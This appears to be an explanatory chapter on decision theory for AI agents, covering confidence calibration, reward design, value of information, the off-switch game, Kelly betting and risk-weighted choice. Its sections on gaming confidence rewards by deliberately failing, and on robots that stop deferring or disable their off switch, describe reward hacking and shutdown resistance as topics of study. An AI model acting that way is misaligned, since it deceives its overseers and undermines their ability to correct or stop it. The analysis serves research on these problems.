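Jobs rated 0.7 succeeded less often than jobs rated 0.6, so the correction merges the two levels and gives both a probability of 22/40, or 0.55. At λ = 2, the agent takes a job only if its probability of success is above two-thirds. Without the correction, it takes all the jobs rated 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, gets 40 successes and 20 failures, and earns 40 − 20 × 2 = 0. With the correction, it takes only the 20 jobs originally rated 0.9 and earns 17 − 3 × 2 = 11.

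These figures make the method look better than it is, because the table was fitted to the same jobs it is judged on. With 20 results per level, chance moves each frequency by about 10 points, and isotonic regression copies much of that noise into the corrected probabilities. An owner with a few hundred results is usually safer with temperature or Platt scaling, which have only one or two numbers to fit. Whichever method she uses, she should check the correction on jobs that weren't used to fit it.

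Neither method improves discrimination much. Temperature scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties. In the example, it raises the area from 0.658 to 0.667 by merging two levels that were in the wrong order. The formula uses only the stated number, so if the agent gives 0.8 to both an easy job and a hopeless one, both become 0.65.

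A correction also becomes inaccurate when the mix of hard and easy jobs changes. An agent that, like Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, hardly adjusts its confidence for difficulty needs one correction for hard jobs and another for easy ones. A single formula fitted to a mixture of the two will be wrong for both.

### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

Changing the model itself offers more room for improvement, but standard training often makes calibration worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program grades them, and training makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward for an answer is then its probability of being right, so even a guess with a 1% chance has a higher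 expected reward than "I don't know", which earns 0. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so the training doesn't keep it accurate.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the instructions for a question should state a confidence target t, with a matching penalty for errors. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal as a quiz in which a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the repair agent's choice with λ = t / (1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With a target of 0.75, an error loses 3 points. Stating the target matters because a 0.6 chance of being right is good enough for some users and far too low for others,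 and a model can't adjust for this difference without being given the penalty.

A quiz with a single confidence target teaches only when to answer at that target. It doesn't produce a probability that people with different penalties for wrong answers could use.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

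correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

One might worry that the two parts conflict. A model could get a perfect Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before, so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the repair agent has two possible diagnoses, one with a 0.7 chance of being correct and the other with a 0.4 chance, their expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.16. The answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a reward of 0.

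Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

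| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | ROC area | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness got the same calibration scores that it would get by claiming certainty in every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its area under the ROC curve of 0.50 means that its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

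The fall in ECE overstates the improvement, because replacing every confidence with 63% would also have brought the error close to zero. The Brier score would then have been about 0.23. RLCR's was 0.21, so the model also gained a little discrimination, as its area of 0.69 confirms. The third row shows another way to gain discrimination, which is to have a second language model, the classifier, read the question and the answer and predict whether the answer is right. Unlike temperature scaling, the classifier can separate two answers to which the first model gives the same confidence, but it requires running two models.

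RLCR did better than the classifier on unfamiliar tasks, especially in discrimination. Damani and colleagues suggest this may be because the model reasons about uncertainty in words, both solves the problem and judges the solution, and keeps adjusting its confidence while its accuracy improves. They don't test which of these matters. RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still 0.21, seven times its figure on HotpotQA, so the training transferred only partly, as it had with people in 1980.

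Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get comparable gains without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, they read the probability it assigns to each confidence from 0 to 100 and average the Brier penalties for those confidences, weighted by their probabilities. Training reduces this average. They also trained on HotpotQA and tested on four other sets of questions. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 on the other sets. For a Qwen model of about the same size, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA and from an average of 0.31 to 0.25 on the others.

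### How a model can game a confidence reward

The choice of the Brier score in RLCR is not a matter of taste. Suppose a developer adds the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness instead. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The score is proper, so the best confidence to state is still p. But at p = 0.5, an honest attempt earns

0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19

on average, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns ln 1 = 0. The repair agent would do better to submit an empty file and state that it won't work. This holds for every job on which its best fix has less than about a 65% chance of success.

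Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. At a tenth of the weight, deliberate failure earns more than an honest attempt only when p is below about 0.0001. The Brier term can cause the same problem if its weight is too high. At double weight, an honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards avoid this. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth reward functions, a model never gains by giving a worse answer or misstating its confidence if and only if three conditions hold:

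- At every q, f′(q) / (1 − q) = −g′(q) / q, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change.
- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- As q approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. If a model with success probability p raises its stated confidence q slightly, it gains p × f′(q) from the cases where it is right and loses (1 − p) × −g′(q) from those where it is wrong, and the two cancel at q = p. The third condition keeps the model from gaining reward by being less accurate. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest near zero confidence, because f rises and g falls as confidence increases. If a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one even there, raising the chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

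RLCR just passes, since f and g are both 0 at q = 0. The doubled Brier term fails, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets all three conditions, but only weakly, since it gives the model no reason to fail on purpose and no reason to report its confidence honestly. The incentive is strict if f always rises and g always falls as q increases.

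The conditions also connect RLCR with Kalai and colleagues' quiz. Suppose a model faces the quiz at every target t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighted average of the resulting rewards meets the conditions. Weighting each target by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward.

If every target counts equally, the reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident error is now unlimited, but the reward can't be gamed, because it lacks the plain logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for a right answer given with too little confidence. This reward also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.039 and stating 0.7 lowers it by only 0.019, whereas under RLCR either lowers it by 0.01. A model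 that can't reach perfect calibration should therefore err towards caution, which would suit an owner whose λ is high. Tan and colleagues tested rewards of both kinds and found that the models' errors tended to be in the predicted directions.

Damani and colleagues tried rewards that could be gamed but did not show clear evidence that any model learned to game them. Tan and colleagues did find gaming on practical sets of questions, where models under such rewards gave wrong answers with low confidence to some questions. Rewards that met the conditions resisted this gaming.

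### The cost in accuracy

In theory, RLCR doesn't trade accuracy for calibration, but this applies to the best possible model, which training doesn't always find. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics. Compared with the plain correctness reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that the expected reward under RLCR, p², barely changes when p, the chance of a correct answer, is close to zero. If a model improves its chance on a hard problem from 5% to 10%, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under the correctness reward but by only 0.0075 under RLCR, so under RLCR it has little to learn from on the hardest problems.

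Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalizes any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalizes the confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the loss of accuracy to between 0.3 and 2.8 points. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE was about 0.5 with the correctness reward, 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR, and 0.16 to 0.19 with RL-ARC.

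With the added penalties, a model scores better by understating its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 0.5 chance of being right does best by stating 0.4. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from lowering the stated confidence of overconfident models, and the same penalties would make an already calibrated model less calibrated.

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty when the possible answers form a short, fixed list. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that decides which unit of a public legal office should handle a court communication. The model outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Because the right option is known for the training examples, developers can apply a proper score directly to those probabilities, without the random trial and error of reinforcement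 learning.

The repair agent's owner could do something similar, since every past job has a recorded outcome. She could train a separate model to read the bug report and the proposed fix and estimate the probability that the fix will work. That model would not write the fix, so it could not improve its score by making the repair fail.

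## Choosing whether to act, decline, ask or gather evidence

So far the repair agent has chosen between taking a job and declining it. In practice, an agent can usually also pass the job to an engineer, try the fix on a copy of the program, or ask the client a question. The expected-value rule covers these options too. A trial or a question doesn't repair anything, so its value comes from the better choice it allows afterwards.

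### The reject option

Engineers who build classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) call declining to answer the "reject option". C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The expected loss of an answer is 1 minus the probability that it is correct, so the classifier should give the most probable answer if its probability is at least 1 − c, and otherwise reject. On this scale, declining a repair has a loss of 1/(1 + λ), which gives the familiar threshold of λ/(1 + λ). An agent that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three diagnoses compares only the 0.5 with the threshold.

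A higher threshold means fewer failures but also fewer jobs. Of the 100 repair jobs in the isotonic regression example, 40% failed. Of the 40 that the agent rated 0.8 or 0.9, 25% failed, and of the 20 it rated 0.9, 15% failed. The improvement depends on the agent's discrimination.

A declined job often goes to someone else. If an engineer would do it instead, and her work is worth h after her fee, the agent should take the job only if the expected value of its own work, p(1 + λ) − λ, is at least h. So p must be at least (λ + h)/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, this threshold is 0.8 when h = 0 and 0.9 when h = 0.5.

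### The value of information

At p = 0.7 and λ = 4, the repair agent should decline. But suppose it can first run a trial that passes 90% of the fixes that would work and 20% of those that would fail. The table shows how much each trial result contributes to each act's expected utility.

| | Trial passes | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 0.63 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.39 | 0.07 − 4 × 0.24 = −0.89 | −0.50 |
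| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the trial, the agent has to commit itself to one row, and the better total is 0. With the trial, it can pick the better entry in each column, taking the job after a pass and declining after a fail, for a total of 0.39. The value of information is the difference between the two:

value of information = Σ P(result) × (best expected utility given that result) − (best expected utility now)

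The agent should therefore run the trial if doing so reduces utility by less than 0.39, on the scale where a successful repair adds 1. A perfectly accurate trial would be worth 0.7, so no evidence about this fix can be worth more.

The trial's value depends on the penalty λ. If λ is below about 0.29, the agent should take the job even after a fail, and if λ is above 10.5, it should decline even after a pass. In both cases the trial is worth nothing, however much it moves the probability. Its value peaks at 0.49 when λ is 2.33, where the agent would be indifferent between taking the job and declining without the trial. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a high chance of failure on a long task is not enough to justify stepping in, because stepping in helps only if it changes the outcome.

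Further trials are worth less as the agent becomes surer. After one pass the probability is 0.913, and a second trial whose errors are independent of the first's is worth 0.19. After two passes, a third trial is worth nothing, because even a fail would leave odds of 5.9 to 1, and the agent needs only 4 to 1 to act. If each trial subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, the agent should run a second trial after the first passes, and then stop.

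An agent that values trials one at a time can also stop too early. At λ = 19, one pass can't justify taking the job, so a single trial is worth 0. But two passes can, and a plan to take the job only after two passes is worth 0.34 before costs.

Thinking for longer is another way of gathering evidence, since it takes time and can change an agent's probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes artificial agents with a separate process that sets how precisely they calculate, so that they put in more effort when more is at stake.

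### Good's theorem

The trial could not lower the agent's expected utility, apart from its cost, because the agent could always ignore the result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any free evidence. Write EU(A given E) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned E. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A given E)

where the maximum is over acts and the sum is over the possible results. The left side picks the best act for each result, as the agent did in each column of the table. The right side picks one act for every result. No row total can exceed the sum of the best entries in each column, which proves the theorem. Evidence has a positive value if some possible result would change the choice.

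Ramsey and Hosiasson had the idea before Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a version in two manuscript pages that Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Skyrms also shows that the idea holds even when the evidence doesn't make the agent certain of any statement, as long as the agent trusts its future probabilities. For example, its current probability for the fix, conditional on later giving the fix 0.9, must be 0.9.

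The theorem assumes that evidence is free, meaning that gathering it uses no resources and leaves the options and their outcomes unchanged. These assumptions are easy to break. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she first reads a plot summary that names the villain, she spoils the novel. A trial on a copy of the program is closer to free than one on the client's live system, because the live trial might damage the data.

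The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the best act. Suppose it expects to misread a third of its trial logs, taking passes for fails and fails for passes, and to act as if it had read them correctly. It then gets the 0.39 from the table two-thirds of the time and −0.89 the rest of the time, so the trial is worth about −0.04 and the agent does better to decline at once. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a realistic agent should always have some doubt of this kind, since exact conditionalization is too hard to compute in general and any physical system can malfunction. Even a small doubt makes refusing free evidence the right choice in some possible situation.

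Finally, the world must not depend on the agent's choices in ways the table leaves out. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would take without any evidence, and puts $1 in that box. A friend who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90% sure that the note is right. If you trust her prediction completely, you expect to get $1 by choosing without reading the note. If you read the note, you would follow it, and your expected payoff would drop to $0.90.

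The theorem fails in Newcomb's problem for Jeffrey's version of the theory, which evaluates an act by the probability of each result given the act. You can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expects you to take only that one, and nothing if she expects you to take both. On Jeffrey's theory you should take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it is full. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside first. Whatever you saw, you would then take both boxes, which is evidence that the closed box is empty, so an agent following Jeffrey's theory refuses to look. A trial on a copied program involves no such predictor, and the agent has more reason to worry about costs and misreading the result than about this problem.

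### Asking a person

An answer from a person is evidence too, and the agent can value it in the same way. Suppose an engineer approves 95% of good fixes and 5% of bad ones, and taking up her time lowers utility by 0.2. Running the trial lowers it by 0.1.

| Option at p = 0.7 and λ = 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the job at once | −0.50 |
| Decline | 0 |
| Run the trial and take the job if it passes | 0.29 |
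| Ask the engineer and take the job if she approves | 0.41 |

Asking is the best option here, but if her time cost 0.4, asking would earn only 0.21 and the trial would be better.

The agent can also ask people what they want, which it can't learn from a trial. Suppose it thinks the penalty λ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. At the average λ of 2.5, taking the job has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05, so the agent should decline. If the client will say which penalty applies, the agent can take the job only when λ = 1, where its expected utility is 0.4. There is a 50% chance of this, so asking raises expected utility by 0.2.

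### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this reasoning to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot aims to maximize the person's utility but is unsure what utility U she would get from an act it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

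Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell in which an assistant named Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her utility from the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and her average utility is then 30. She refuses with probability 0.4, which gives 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice refuses when the booking would have negative utility.

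Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the gain from deferring over the next best option is

min { P(U > 0) × E[U given U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U given U < 0] }

where E means the average. For the hotel this is the smaller of 18 and 8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. Even a confident robot has some reason to defer. If Rob believes the utility lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

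### When the person makes mistakes

Such a small gain doesn't survive many mistakes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever she really wants. Asking then has an expected utility of

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%, as Neth calculates. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general version of this sum, which allows different error rates for good and bad acts. With the wider uncertainty of −40 to 60, it implies that Rob should keep asking until ε reaches 31%. The less certain the robot is, the more mistakes it should put up with.

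It also matters which mistakes the person makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves an act of utility U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If β = 2 and U lies between −10 and 90, she errs about 2.8% of the time, more than twice the limit for uniform mistakes. Rob still gains about 0.44 by asking, because most of her errors concern bookings that matter little to her. In the paper's example of the other extreme, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

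Neth points out that deferring is different from learning, so Good's theorem does not apply to a robot that has to do what the person says. If Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob starts out 90% sure that she would like the hotel, he would still think it worth booking after she refused. If he could decide for himself after hearing her answer, he would listen and book it anyway. The original argument was meant to secure deference without anyone having to specify the robot's values correctly. But when the person makes mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which may be just as hard to specify. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is still necessary, because a robot that is certain about a person's utility will disable its switch if her rationality is limited.

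People may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
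|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant never needs to act without asking if the person knows everything it knows. When the person knows only part of what the assistant knows, however, giving them more information can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often.

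### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The robot gains less from deferring as it becomes less uncertain. If Rob has watched Alice choose hotels for years and puts her utility between 20 and 30, her answer can't improve his choice, and any chance that she answers wrongly makes asking worse than booking. Arbital's *updated deference* raises this as an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. An AI that can learn people's values by observing them will eventually have no reason to defer. It may also foresee this and avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

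Giving a robot doubt that no observation can settle doesn't help, because the robot would maximize the average of the remaining possibilities as if it had one fixed goal. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't work either, because it couldn't tell which acts were worth proposing.

A robot that stops deferring may do little harm if it has learned the right values, but it is dangerous if its initial beliefs exclude the truth. Suppose Rob's model of Alice leaves out her dislike of noise. More observations could make him certain of the wrong utility, and he would then treat her refusal as a mistake. The off-switch result is a sound account of when asking is useful, but it can't guarantee that an agent will ask when its values are wrong.

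### Repeated stakes and the Kelly rule

Utilities from separate jobs have so far simply added up. An agent that stakes a share of its money each time faces a different problem, because each loss reduces what it can stake on the next job. Suppose clients require a deposit, which they return doubled if the fix works and keep if it fails. The agent stakes a share f of its reserve on every job. After n jobs with w successes, its reserve has grown by a factor of

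(1 + f)^w × (1 − f)^(n − w)

Over many jobs, the share of successes approaches the true probability p. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the long-run growth rate per job:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Suppose an agent stakes a share f of its reserve on an even-odds bet that it has probability p of winning. The expected logarithm of its reserve is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. If each dollar staked wins b dollars instead of one, the best share is p − (1 − p)/b. John Kelly of Bell Labs published this rule in 1956. At even odds, an agent with a 55% chance of success should stake 10% of its reserve, and one with a chance of 50% or less should stake nothing.

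The rule is very sensitive to overconfidence. In the table, every job has a 55% chance of success. The agent starts with $1,000 and stakes what the rule recommends for the probability it believes. The last column shows its reserve after 100 jobs, 55 of which succeed.

| Believed probability | Share staked | Growth rate per job | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.0038 | $1,455 |
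| 55% | 10% | 0.0050 | $1,650 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | $986 |
| 65% | 30% | −0.0162 | $198 |

If the true probability is 55%, an agent that believes it is 65% stakes 30% of its reserve on each job and loses about four-fifths of the reserve, even though every job has a positive expected profit. Overestimating the probability by 5 percentage points is enough to wipe out the growth. Underestimating it by the same amount loses no money but forgoes the growth, so gamblers and investors who distrust their estimates often stake half of what the rule recommends. At the true 55%, staking half keeps three-quarters of the growth.

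The average reserve is misleading here. At a stake of 30%, it grows by 3% per job and reaches about $19,200 after 100 jobs, but a few very lucky runs account for most of it. An agent that maximized expected money would stake everything on every job and have about a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding ruin for ten jobs.

The Kelly rule maximizes expected utility for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Given enough jobs, an agent that follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than one that stakes any other fixed share. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this doesn't make the rule right for everyone, since a person who valued every extra dollar equally could reasonably prefer a small chance of a fortune. But the rule suits an agent whose reserve has to last.

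### Why maximize an expectation in a single choice?

The oldest argument for the expected-value rule also relies on repetition. Suppose an agent takes 100 independent jobs at λ = 4, each with a 0.9 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1 chance of losing 4. Its expected total is 50, with a standard deviation of 15, and the chance of an overall loss is well below 1%. An agent that takes only one such job has a 10% chance of losing 4 and cannot receive the average of 0.5.

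Even a one-off choice is one of many an agent makes, so good and bad luck should even out across different kinds of choice if each stake is small compared with the total. This argument fails if one loss would end the series of choices or outweigh everything else, and it gives little support for gambles on tiny probabilities of vast stakes.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give a reason that doesn't depend on repetition, since their axioms apply to a single choice. The disputed axiom is Independence, the condition that a part shared by two lotteries should not affect the choice between them. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that test it. Here they are as draws from 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars:

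| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, and D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D's prize is larger. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller, so no utilities can fit both preferences.

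### Buchak's risk-weighted alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this pattern can be rational. In her theory, an agent has a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For an act with two outcomes, this gives

U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)]

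where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and each act's value equals the average of the worse of two independent tries at it.

With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, A is worth 1 and B 0.99, while D is worth 0.020 and C 0.012. The theory therefore allows both common preferences, A over B and D over C. With the same r, the repair agent needs p² ≥ λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 4 its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.894.

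Defenders of expected utility often reply that getting nothing under B, after turning down a guaranteed million, may feel worse than getting nothing under D. If so, the Allais table treats two different outcomes as the same, and the preferences don't break the axiom. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly allows for agents who care about risk or regret. But if any feature of a gamble can count as part of its outcome, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences.

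A more practical objection is that this kind of agent can be required to refuse free evidence. Suppose the repair agent uses r(p) = p² at λ = 4 and gives a fix a 0.985 probability of working. Taking the job at once is worth 0.85. If the agent first runs the same trial for free, a failed trial would lower the probability to 0.891, just under its threshold, and it would decline the job. Before the trial, the plan to run it and act on the result is worth only 0.76, so the agent should refuse the trial. Neth explains that such agents give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, which here means a good fix that fails its trial. An expected-utility agent would take the job after either result, so the trial would do it no harm. Buchak accepts that avoiding free evidence can be rational. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that theories for agents without precise probabilities face the same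 problem.

The theory's recommendations also depend a good deal on what counts as one choice. At λ = 4, a job with a 0.85 chance of success is worth −0.39 to the risk-weighted agent, so the agent declines it. A batch of 100 such jobs, all independent, has an expected total of 25 and is worth about 15 to the same agent, because the risks largely cancel out. If the agent considers the jobs one by one, it turns down all 100, even though it would accept them as a batch. An agent with a steady supply of similar jobs therefore has good reason to use expected utility for each one. This argument doesn't apply to a large stake that will never recur, where the case for maximizing expected utility depends on accepting Independence.

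## Representing how firm a probability is

Someone who has examined a penny and found it fair will give it a 50% chance of landing heads. The physicist Edwin Jaynes wrote that, based on what he had read, he would also give about 50% to the claim that there was once life on Mars. These probabilities rest on different evidence, so a few more tosses would hardly change the probability of heads, while a single fossil from Mars would raise the probability of past life there nearly to 1. So far the repair agent has acted on its probability of 0.7 without recording how easily new evidence could change it.

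### A distribution over the success rate

Suppose the agent has two methods of repair. The old one has worked on 49 of 98 jobs, and the agent has never tried the new one. It gives each a 0.5 probability of working on the next job. To represent how firm each probability is, the agent can treat each method's long-run success rate as an unknown quantity θ and assign a probability distribution over its possible values from 0 to 1.

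Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this. Beta(α, β) gives each success rate a weight proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

and has a mean of α / (α + β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so all success rates are equally likely. Beta(50, 50) is a narrow hump around 0.5, with about 95% of its weight between 0.40 and 0.60.

To update these distributions, the agent adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure, so it needs to remember only the two counts, as Skyrms explains in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*. If the agent began with Beta(1, 1) for both methods, it now has Beta(50, 50) for the old one. Starting from the flat Beta(1, 1), the probability of another success after M successes and N failures is (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), a result given in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* and many textbooks.

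The imaginary cases that the agent added to its record of timing faults work the same way. Combined with the real cases, they give a Beta(28, 12) distribution, whose mean is the agent's probability of 0.7.

| | New method, Beta(1, 1) | Old method, Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success on the next job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, after one more success | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Probability that the next two jobs both succeed | 0.333 | 0.252 |
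| Probability that at least one of the next two succeeds | 0.667 | 0.748 |

### When only the mean matters

If the success rate is θ, taking one job has an expected utility of θ(1 + λ) − λ. The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over its distribution. Since θ appears only to the first power,

E[θ(1 + λ) − λ] = E[θ](1 + λ) − λ

and the answer depends only on the mean. The two methods are therefore worth the same on the next job, whatever the penalty.

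Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper written in 1987, gives a general version. Suppose an agent gives weight wᵢ to the hypothesis that Pᵢ is the right set of probabilities. The expected utility of act A is then

Σᵢ wᵢ × Σₛ Pᵢ(s) × U(A, s) = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(s)] × U(A, s)

where s runs over the states. The square brackets hold a single ordinary probability for each state. An agent that averages its probabilities first and then chooses will pick the same act as one that carries the whole distribution through the calculation.

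The payoff has to be linear in the chance of success, θ, but not in money. For a single Kelly bet, the expected logarithm of the agent's reserve is linear in θ, so the mean is enough to set the stake. Many people would still rather bet once on a tested coin than on an untested one. Some rules for agents without a single probability allow for that preference, but expected utility does not.

### Where the spread changes the choice

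The chance that two jobs both succeed is the average of θ², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. That is 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 for the new method and 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525 for the old one. Suppose a client pays the agent 1 if two repairs by the same method both work, and the agent loses 0.4 otherwise. The threshold for accepting is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286, so the agent should accept if it must use the new method and refuse if it must use the old one. The untested method is the better choice because a first success makes a second more likely. If one success out of two is enough but the agent loses 2.5 otherwise, the threshold is 0.714 and only the old method clears it.

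Linked outcomes matter more over a long series. If the agent commits to one method for 100 jobs, it expects 50 successes with either method. But with the new method every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so there is a 30% chance of fewer than 30 successes, compared with well below 1% for the old method. An agent whose reserve can't cover 70 failures should use the old method.

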